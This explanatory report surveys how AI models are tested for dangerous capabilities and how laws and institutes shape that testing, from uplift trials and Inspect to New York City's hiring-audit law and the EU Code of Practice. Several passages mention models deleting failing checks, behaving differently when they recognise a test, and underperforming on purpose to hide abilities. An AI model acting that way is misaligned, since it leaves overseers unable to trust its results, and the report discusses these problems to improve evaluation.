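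People worried about biological attacks raised the question of how much AI adds to a malicious person's chances, and safety policies made it urgent. Around early 2025, models began to beat experts on biology quizzes, which gave a company whose policy depended on ruling out serious uplift a reason to pay for stronger evidence. RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all cited policy or safety reasons for their studies, and organizations with the same concerns provided most of the funding for the laboratory trial.

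But the demand has produced few trials. More than two years passed between the first safety framework and the publication of a large laboratory trial, and the METR post says the trial should have happened sooner. In March 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) was still urging developers to make evidence of harmful uplift as routine as benchmark scores.

### Which trials would exist anyway

People were also running trials of AI assistance for many other reasons. Only seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees dealt with worst-case misuse. The others covered subjects such as medicine and software engineering.

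In a well-known 2025 trial, METR chose at random, task by task, whether experienced programmers could use AI, and found that the tools did not make them faster. Comparing each person's work with and without AI takes far fewer people than comparing two separate groups. Employers and toolmakers have reasons to want such results. The trial is an imperfect point of comparison, though, because METR studies whether AI could speed up AI research, which it regards as a possible danger.

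Education provides a clearer case. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*) and found that giving a class access to an AI tutor lowered its grades. The trial was 15 times the size of Active Site's, and no safety policy called for it. Universities already have students, courses and grades, so large trials are much easier to run there than in a laboratory with beginners.

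A business study came closest to addressing the same question as the biology trials. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly gave some of 573 consultants access to ChatGPT and training in its use, then set them data science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants with AI did better than those without, but not as well as professional data scientists. This was effectively an uplift trial, since it tested whether AI lets novices do an expert's work. The consulting firm BCG provided the participants and wanted the answer for commercial reasons.

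Some trials of laboratory skills would probably have happened without governance demand. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of whether GPT-4o could help people with standard biological work. The laboratory wanted to advance bioscience as well as understand the risks. Drug companies and universities would also like to know whether AI can train technicians faster.

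But they would have designed a different trial. An employer who wanted beginners to learn laboratory work would give them an instructor and a written procedure, then test whether AI added anything. Active Site withheld both because it was simulating someone who has to learn in secret. Commercial researchers would have little reason to remove a model's safeguards, and even less to pay people to plan an attack. Without governance demand, researchers would probably have good evidence by now on how much AI helps students, consultants and perhaps trainee technicians, but very little on how much it would help an attacker working alone.

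## Government testing institutes and their shared tools

One argument for governments to test AI models themselves is that hardly anyone has a commercial reason to pay for trials of whether AI helps attackers. The UK began building a team to do this in November 2023, at what is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States founded a similar body soon afterwards.

Unlike most academics, government testers can draw on secret information about real attackers, and some companies let them test models before release. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes three tiers of testing that the institute was still trying out. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including the write-up. If they show a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another week or two drawing out more of what the model can do. The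 most serious cases lead to weeks of work by outside experts and sometimes a human uplift trial. The institute did not yet know how often a quick test would miss something that a slower one would find.

### Inspect and its academic predecessor

Anyone who tests a model needs software that sends it questions, records its answers and scores them. The UK institute wrote its own, called Inspect, and released it for free in May 2024. The main example in the documentation (UK AISI, *Inspect*) tests whether a model can work out what other people believe. The dataset contains short stories in which characters move objects around, each with the correct answer. A "solver" has the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. A "scorer" passes the result to a model for grading. A tester can run the same test on a rival company's model by changing little more than a name in the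 command.

Academics already had software that did much of what Inspect does. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had been developing its Language Model Evaluation Harness for about three years when Inspect came out. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as letting researchers run any benchmark on any model reproducibly. This matters because scores can depend heavily on the prompt. On ARC, a science exam, Mistral-7B beat EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX by 12 percentage points with one common style of prompt and by 46 points with another. The harness gives each test a sensible default prompt, can save every answer, and reports standard errors automatically.

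Inspect's main addition was support for agents, models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. An agent that can run code might damage the tester's computer or reach the internet, so Inspect can confine it to an isolated environment called a sandbox. Testers can also use Inspect to give people the same computing tasks and compare them with models. The EleutherAI team concentrated on multiple-choice tests, which it knew best.

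Other safety organisations had also built software for agents but switched to Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo Research did so after a three-month trial. Apollo expected to lose some control over the design and to spend weeks converting its old tests. But it had found translating tests into its partners' software painful, and it was impressed that Inspect's developers often answered complicated questions within hours. METR also chose Inspect, and *Vivaria*, the page for METR's earlier tool, now recommends Inspect for new projects.

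UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Inspect has more than 240 contributors and over 200 ready-made tests. It also quotes Apollo on features that would have taken Apollo months to build, although these were features Apollo expected Inspect to add later. The ready-made tests come from a companion project that the institute developed with two outside organisations. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes the project as a collection of community-contributed benchmarks, which means much of what people run on Inspect began as academic work.

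Inspect exists because a government wanted to test models. Without Inspect, METR and Apollo would probably have kept their own tools for longer or agreed on some other free one. Inspect makes a good test easier to repeat and share, though it doesn't make a bad one valid, and the institute has paid people to maintain it. Research incentives for that kind of maintenance had been weak, as Stanford found with HELM.

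### From hacking contests to simulated networks

Tests of hacking ability show in more detail what governments added to a method that others had invented. Security professionals have long practised with "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a computer to find a hidden piece of text. In 2024 Stanford researchers turned 40 tasks from four such contests into a benchmark called Cybench. A program can score these tasks because a player either finds the text or doesn't. The contests also recorded how long the fastest human team took on each task, which gives a measure of difficulty. The best model at the time solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks without hints, and no model solved one that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

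The Stanford team wanted to help policymakers and AI companies measure the risk, but it also mentioned using AI to test an organisation's defences, which is a commercial service. Governments adopted the same format. UK AISI reported using capture-the-flag tasks extensively, and its collection of ready-made tests, *inspect-evals*, includes Cybench. The institute found that a model could do well in one area of hacking and badly in another, so a low score in one area was not very reassuring. It also wondered whether to keep writing narrow tasks or to build larger, more realistic ones.

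It went on to build larger ones, including a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model could look nearly perfect on short tasks and still usually fail at the whole attack. If it had a 95% chance of success at each step, and the steps were independent, its chance of completing all 32 would be 0.95³², or about 19%.

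In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole sequence in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. By then the best models could solve nearly all of Cybench. The simulated network was clearly more realistic, but it had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

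Governance demand probably sped up this work, but others also had reasons to do it. Armies and security firms had trained people on simulated networks for years, and a firm that sells automated security testing would want to try AI on them. It would have less reason to publish the results, especially if its own product did badly.

### What the official guidance asks for

Governments have also tried to get other testers to work more carefully. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST, which houses the American testing centre, published draft guidance, AI 800-2. In July, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the EU, followed with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Both documents are voluntary and deal mainly with tests that a computer can score.

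In its draft, NIST asks testers to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. It also advises them to report uncertainty, avoid sweeping conclusions and think carefully before giving a model internet access, since the model might look up the answers (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

The network's document gives more detailed advice to outside testers. They should check that a benchmark measures the ability they care about, start with a small trial run, keep full records, and compare automated grades with human ones. They should also use separate questions for tuning their prompts and for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test.

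This split prevents testers from choosing a prompt that happens to suit the final questions, but it makes the final score less precise. A test with 500 questions would leave only 100 to 150 for that score. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error would rise from 1.8 percentage points to between 3.3 and 4.0. The network adds that a very large test can use a smaller share of its questions for tuning.

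Few of these practices were new. UK AISI itself had described separating tuning questions from test questions as standard practice in machine learning. Biderman and colleagues had already recommended reporting uncertainty, testing in realistic conditions and reading individual answers, and their software had options for trial runs and full records. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked the public which of its draft practices were "emerging" and which already existed. Academics sent in their own research. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented its researchers' recent findings on how reliable AI agents are.

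The newer advice concerns problems that arise in testing capable models. A model may delete a failing check instead of fixing the code, or behave differently when it recognises a test. The network refers testers to a NIST paper on cheating and a joint British and American paper on analysing records of model behaviour. It also cites UK research showing that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers allow them more computation. Here the institutes learned something by running tests themselves, as defenders of dangerous capability evaluations would expect.

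But the network's document leaves out most of what makes those evaluations difficult. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the result, and it excludes attacks on safeguards, human uplift trials and tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for most problems specific to testing agents. NIST has since started to address how to build tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft with a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own.

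Writing down existing methods can still be useful, because most benchmark papers in the review by Bean and colleagues had no uncertainty estimates. A government department could refuse to buy a model whose evaluation results lack them. Governance demand would then spread methods that already existed.

### Two tests with hidden questions

NIST also launched a testing platform in July 2026. Organisations with unpublished data can submit it along with a task, and developers can submit models, which NIST runs on the hidden data. According to NIST (2026), data owners learn how top models perform on their data without releasing it, and developers get a comparison that contamination shouldn't affect. NIST hopes to eventually offer hundreds of tests.

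NIST's evaluation platform started with three tests, on quantum devices, genomics and video of public safety events, and had results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* warn that success on these tasks doesn't predict success on others. The platform's test data is hidden, as it was when NIST scored DARPA's speech recognition groups in the 1980s. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the platform as a way to promote AI research, and none of the first three tests concerns a dangerous capability, so the government is mostly supporting research here.

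DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, had a much clearer governance purpose. Scale AI and the US centre agreed to work together in February 2025 and released it 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts prepared 600 questions about chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

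Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can refuse fairly easily. A careful attacker would ask something that looks more innocent, so DualChem's ambiguous questions are more realistic. Scale tested about 30 models, which were right about half the time on average, and the best was right roughly 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

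Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. DualChem can't measure that directly, because it tests models and not people, but it can help testers decide which models to study in a human trial.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. That is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. They have reason to want to, because Scale had described every task in SWE-Bench Pro as human-verified and OpenAI later judged about 30% of the public ones to be broken. Scale also has a commercial interest in the project because it sells testing services to governments, and its policy chief told FedScoop that it could build similar benchmarks in any field they choose. Still, a company would have had little reason to build this benchmark without a government that wanted it.

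### Changes at the US centre

The American centre has had three names in three years. It started as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after an order of September 29, 2026, and NIST is also replacing its own terminology under that order. The UK institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the international network later dropped "Safety" from its name too.

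These changes offered a test of the two explanations because they might have reduced the demand for safety testing. Much of the technical work continued. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* still credits the centre with founding the network in 2024, and the agreement with Scale outlasted both renamings. AI 800-2 also came out after the first renaming. Either the demand didn't fall much or the work didn't depend on the institute's stated mission.

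A sharper change came in June 2026. Officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a US senator, raised the reported halt in a June 26 letter to two White House officials and noted that the order gave instructions to the Treasury secretary and the head of the National Security Agency. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued in a statement that the centre's published research helps companies that build models and benchmarks.

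The halt seems to have been partial. NIST's website lists an item about a Chinese model released in mid-August and later guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. Reports on American companies' unreleased models are more sensitive, and more useful for judging whether the testing works.

On August 3 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that three senior staff at the US AI testing centre would move closer to the White House, a change attributed to poor coordination with the centre's parent, the Commerce Department.

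By November some critics feared that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) also gives the opposite view, that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, both of which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent head. OpenAI was among those asking for the centre to get more support.

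Government interest in testing grew during 2026, while the centre lost leaders and published less. The defenders assume that demand will bring both exposure and money, but here it came with less exposure and no visible increase in money. Outsiders can't judge whether the tests got better or worse, so these months are weaker evidence for choosing between the two explanations than a public change in funding would have been.

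### Can secret methods improve the field?

NIST's speech tests worked well with hidden recordings because everyone knew how NIST calculated the score. If the method is also secret, outsiders can't check it for mistakes or use it themselves. Outsiders were able to find the wrong answers in MMLU and the weakness in METR's formula because the questions or the data were public.

There are good reasons to keep some testing secret. UK AISI explains that a realistic account of how an attack might happen often requires highly sensitive information, so a fully public test might have to be less accurate or more dangerous. Secret testing can also help developers find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards. Testers gain experience from it, although an agency that keeps losing its leaders may lose some of that experience.

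UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's institute that testers should publish their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as weapons-related questions and techniques for bypassing safeguards. This would let outsiders criticise most of the reasoning. The undisclosed American framework doesn't meet that standard, because even its measures are secret. It might improve testing inside the government, but it can't help anyone else much until officials publish more.

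### Certification and a clearinghouse

UK AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a model as safe. It hoped eventually to define in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed each danger threshold.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed five questions on which the network had not agreed. By July, members had published papers on three of them: what to share, what to prioritize when money is short, and how to test whole AI systems instead of just models. The other two were how flexible report templates should be and whether tests should start from an account of how harm could occur. The last question matters most for certification, because without such an account it is unclear what a certificate would guarantee.

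The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit outside auditors, collect fees from participating companies, and assign an auditor to each job, so that companies could no longer pick the auditor most likely to approve of them. The proposal describes safety claims as relying entirely on companies and the testers they select, which overstates the problem, since the British and American institutes also test models. But those institutes depend on companies' cooperation, and one of the proposal's two writers is among the critics worried about the American institute's independence.

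The clearinghouse would provide steady funding and distance from the companies, which government demand has not reliably produced. Voluntary fees are a weakness because the company with the most to hide could decline to join. Accreditation also requires some agreement on what good testing is. The network's guidance would make a reasonable checklist for statistics and record-keeping, but an auditor could follow all of it and still have no reliable way to judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

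## Laws that require AI testing

Companies can ignore the institutes' guidance because it is voluntary, but they have less choice about obeying a law. If legal stakes improve tests, tests should have improved wherever a law has required AI testing for several years. The best-documented example is a New York City law on hiring software. It does not address dangerous capabilities, but it has required yearly independent audits since July 2023, two years before the EU required anything similar from the developers of the most capable AI models.

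### The impact ratio

Many employers use software to score or filter job applicants. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids them to do so unless an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The city's rules for applying the law, which it completed in 2023, specify the calculation:

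impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If the software advances 30% of applicants in one group and 50% in another, the first group's impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. The auditor calculates impact ratios for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

The formula comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. An employer can defend a lower ratio by showing that the procedure measures something the job requires. New York adopted the formula without the threshold, so Local Law 144 allows an employer to keep using software with a ratio of 0.6 after publishing the number.

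The law started with a 45-year-old measure that doesn't always suit modern software. When a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rate is 4% for women and 16% for men, a ratio of 0.25 that the required audit would not detect.

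The minimum calculations don't include error bars either. In the city's worked example, the software advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it advanced one more, the ratio would be 0.90. The rules deal with small groups by letting auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

### What employers published

In autumn 2023, researchers at Cornell University and their partners had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits. The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

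Many reports are missing, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether a given employer broke the law or had no covered software. The paper calls this situation "null compliance." The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

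The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. For some employers, breaking the law was presumably less risky than publishing. A low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

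*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected a larger set of audits, 116 in total, going up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier finding than it looks, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%.

The audits were poor. Some used made-up applicants, which the rules allow when there isn't enough real data. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit contained no information about the software. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Although the formula is a single division, auditors had evidently disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

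Missing data was a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9 for women, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and their ratio would be 0.75. If it advanced all 20, the ratio would be 1.08. By this method, 70% of the ratios the team could check could be below 0.8. This estimate is close to a worst case, and it falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the others.

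### Why so little method followed

One reason is that the law specifies which metric auditors must use. Researchers have proposed measures that better account for the cut-off scores employers use, but an auditor who adopts one still has to calculate the official ratio and gets no legal credit for the extra work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their company, Eticas.ai, built to help employers comply. The law therefore led to a new product, but the company built it by adapting a broader bias-auditing method that predated the law.

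The city revised the calculation for scoring tools between its first and second drafts, after comments from employers, auditors and campaigners. Officials could improve the method while they were still writing the rules, but auditors have had to use the same formula since then.

The law was also too vague about how to conduct audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. These choices largely determine whether the ratio is meaningful.

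New York State's comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of state auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. City staff had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

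Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. It had rarely looked for violations on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows it to do so, whereas *Null Compliance* read the law as giving the city no such power. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.

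WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible department now has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. If the audits improve as enforcement gets tougher, that would be much better evidence for the defenders than the law's first three years provided.

Local Law 144 is a fair test of whether a legal duty alone improves measurement, and in this case it didn't. It is a weaker test of what a demanding law would do, since employers risked little by using a bad audit and could lose a lot by publishing an honest one. The best new method to come out of this was probably the calculation for missing data, which researchers at a civil liberties group and several universities developed. No rule required it, but without the law they would have had no audits to analyse.

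### A standard that can move

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't prescribe a formula. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

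The phrase "state of the art" needs interpretation, and the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to supply it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The chapter on safety and security makes several demands of evaluators:

- Their results should reflect the model and not flaws in the test, should hold outside the test, and should be reproducible. The Code mentions adequate sample sizes, statistical power and keeping test questions out of training data.
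- They should try to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose.
- They should explore the model in an open-ended way as well as running set tests.
- They need suitable expertise, enough time and enough access to the model.
- Independent outside evaluators should usually take part. Exceptions apply if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company can't find anyone qualified.

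The Code sets a far better standard than a single ratio, because it covers validity, precision and realism. An auditor who tested a model on random numbers would clearly fail to meet it. But hardly any of it was new in 2025, and the Code's effect was to turn existing good practice into something close to a duty. Statisticians had long known about sample sizes, Anthropic had already found that weak prompting made its models look less capable than they were, and RAND and OpenAI had published human uplift studies, one of the Code's examples of suitable methods, in January 2024.

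A moving standard could still speed up progress. When one company shows that a better test is practical, regulators can expect the others to adopt it. The first company's incentive is less clear, because it may have to pass any stricter test it invents. Companies might prefer to leave that work to academics and government institutes.

So far there is little public evidence that the Act has changed how companies test. The main signatories already had safety frameworks, and they send their detailed reports to the Commission's AI Office without having to publish them in full. Amazon's uplift trial came after the duties began, but its criteria came from companies' own frameworks. Enforcement has been possible for only four months, which is too short a time to expect much effect.

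The clearest effect of these laws is on public funding. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including evaluations for weapons-related risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The office had a duty to check companies' tests, so it needed its own expertise. This closely matches the defenders' argument through its third step, in which exposure brings money. We don't yet know whether the money will lead to better tests.

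### California and New York State

California and New York have passed laws that regulate disclosure more than testing. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and the company must publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a new model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

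Neither law lists tests that a developer must run. A company may comply by accurately describing a weak method, but it breaks the law if it promises a strong method and doesn't carry it out. This makes companies' promises more binding, but it could also make them vaguer, since a precise promise is easier to break. Anthropic had moved away from naming its decisive tests in advance before either law took effect, so that trend had other causes.

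A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system centred on hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the system's classified benchmark, which the government uses to decide which models it will ask to see before release. The head of the National Security Agency has authority to set the standard and decide which models meet it. Here the government did ask for a new test, but outsiders can't check it or learn from it.

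### Which came first

The dates are awkward for anyone who believes that binding law drove the main advances.

| Date | Evaluation method | Binding duty takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MMLU | |
| 2022 | HELM | |
| First half of 2023 | Tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself; Arena | |
| July 2023 | | New York City's bias audits |
| September–October 2023 | First company safety framework; SWE-bench | |
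| January 2024 | RAND's and OpenAI's uplift studies | |
| May–November 2024 | Inspect; SWE-bench Verified; Miller's error bars | |
| March–May 2025 | METR's time horizon; Anthropic's planning trial | |
| August 2025 | | EU evaluation duties |
| January 2026 | | California's SB 53 |
| August 2026 | | EU enforcement powers |
| January 2027 | | New York's RAISE Act |

Every binding duty in the table came after all the methods, except New York City's audits, which concern a different kind of software. The later duties therefore can't have caused the methods and could only have affected later refinements, such as METR's harder tasks of November 2026.

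Benchmark builders could also have been responding to laws they expected. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the first draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. Lawmakers worked out those rules mainly in 2022 and 2023 and reached a political deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024. MMLU came too early to be a response to the rules on general-purpose models. HELM, Arena and SWE-bench overlapped with the negotiations, but their builders gave scientific or practical reasons for creating them.

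Anticipation of laws is a more plausible motive for the safety tests developed from 2023 onwards. Apollo Research's essay on a science of evals came out a month after the political agreement on the EU AI Act, and RAND and METR also mentioned policy or governance when they published their work. This is decent evidence that the three organizations expected someone in authority to use the results, but weaker evidence that they had a particular law in mind.

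### When test results lead to laws

AI test results have also influenced legislation. California's governor vetoed an earlier and stricter AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In their final report, in June 2025, the experts argued that the evidence of danger had grown since their March draft, and cited AI companies' own test results, including results on biological weapons. The senator behind SB 53 then expanded the bill to follow many of the report's recommendations, and the governor signed it in September 2025. The test results reached the people who shaped the bill, but they were one influence among several, and nobody can say whether it would have passed without them.

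Tests can also make a law practical. Legislators are reluctant to demand something that nobody knows how to do, so a testing requirement is easier to write when there are organisations that can test a model. Company frameworks helped in the same way, since lawmakers could require documents that companies were already publishing.

Some people in AI safety think the overall effect of testing on lawmaking could be negative. A report that a model can't yet help cause a catastrophe may reassure politicians who would otherwise have acted. A system built around looking for danger may also leave outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove that it is safe. These critics have a point about the burden of proof, but laws can place it on developers and still use tests. The reassurance is harder to avoid, because an honest tester has to publish reassuring results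 too.

This reverse effect makes it harder to judge the defenders' argument. If good tests help bring about laws, the two will tend to appear together even if the laws do nothing to improve the tests.

### Making developers defend their tests

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a developer who uses tests to claim that a model is safe should be legally required to list the assumptions behind that claim and justify them to outside experts. It also argues that development should stop if the justifications are inadequate, just as it should if a test reveals danger. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

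For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions:

1. The testers have thought of every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
2. The substitute tasks are valid. If a model fails at the harmless substitute, it must also be unable to do the dangerous task. This breaks down if the model could reach the same result by a route that the testers didn't consider.
3. The testers have brought out the model's full ability, so that a low score doesn't merely reflect a bad prompt or a model that is hiding what it can do.

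Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to defend these assumptions when the danger comes from human criminals. For example, if testers can use a version of the model without safety training and adapt it further, while the public gets only restricted access, the testers should be able to bring out more of the model's abilities than an attacker could. The assumptions are much harder to defend when the danger comes from an AI acting on its own, because it may find methods that no human has thought of, and nobody knows how to confirm that testers have reached the limit of its abilities.

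Predicting the next model's abilities requires further assumptions. One is that there will be a large enough gap in computing power between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can robustly justify this assumption. Anthropic had dropped its numerical safety margin a month earlier for much the same reason.

Such a duty would probably improve testing methods more than New York City's formula did. An auditor would have to explain why randomly generated scores represent real applicants, or why the median matters when the employer interviews only the top tenth. In biology, a company would have to show that its quizzes and written plans predict success in a laboratory, which would give it a reason to pay for trials that compare the two. The EU's Code already goes partway by asking signatories to justify their judgement that a model's risks are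 acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold.

The proposal is much stricter than the Code about what happens next, and this is its weakest point. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so a regulator who applied the rule literally might have to halt the development of advanced AI. They would accept that result, but most governments wouldn't. A regulator under pressure to avoid a halt might accept weak justifications, a risk that Karnofsky's account of Anthropic makes plausible. Companies could also learn which standard paragraphs get approved and reuse them for every model.

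The rule would therefore depend on reviewers who can recognise a bad argument and are free to reject it. New York City's reviewers missed most of the potential problems that the state later found in audits, even though these audits required little more than counting and division.
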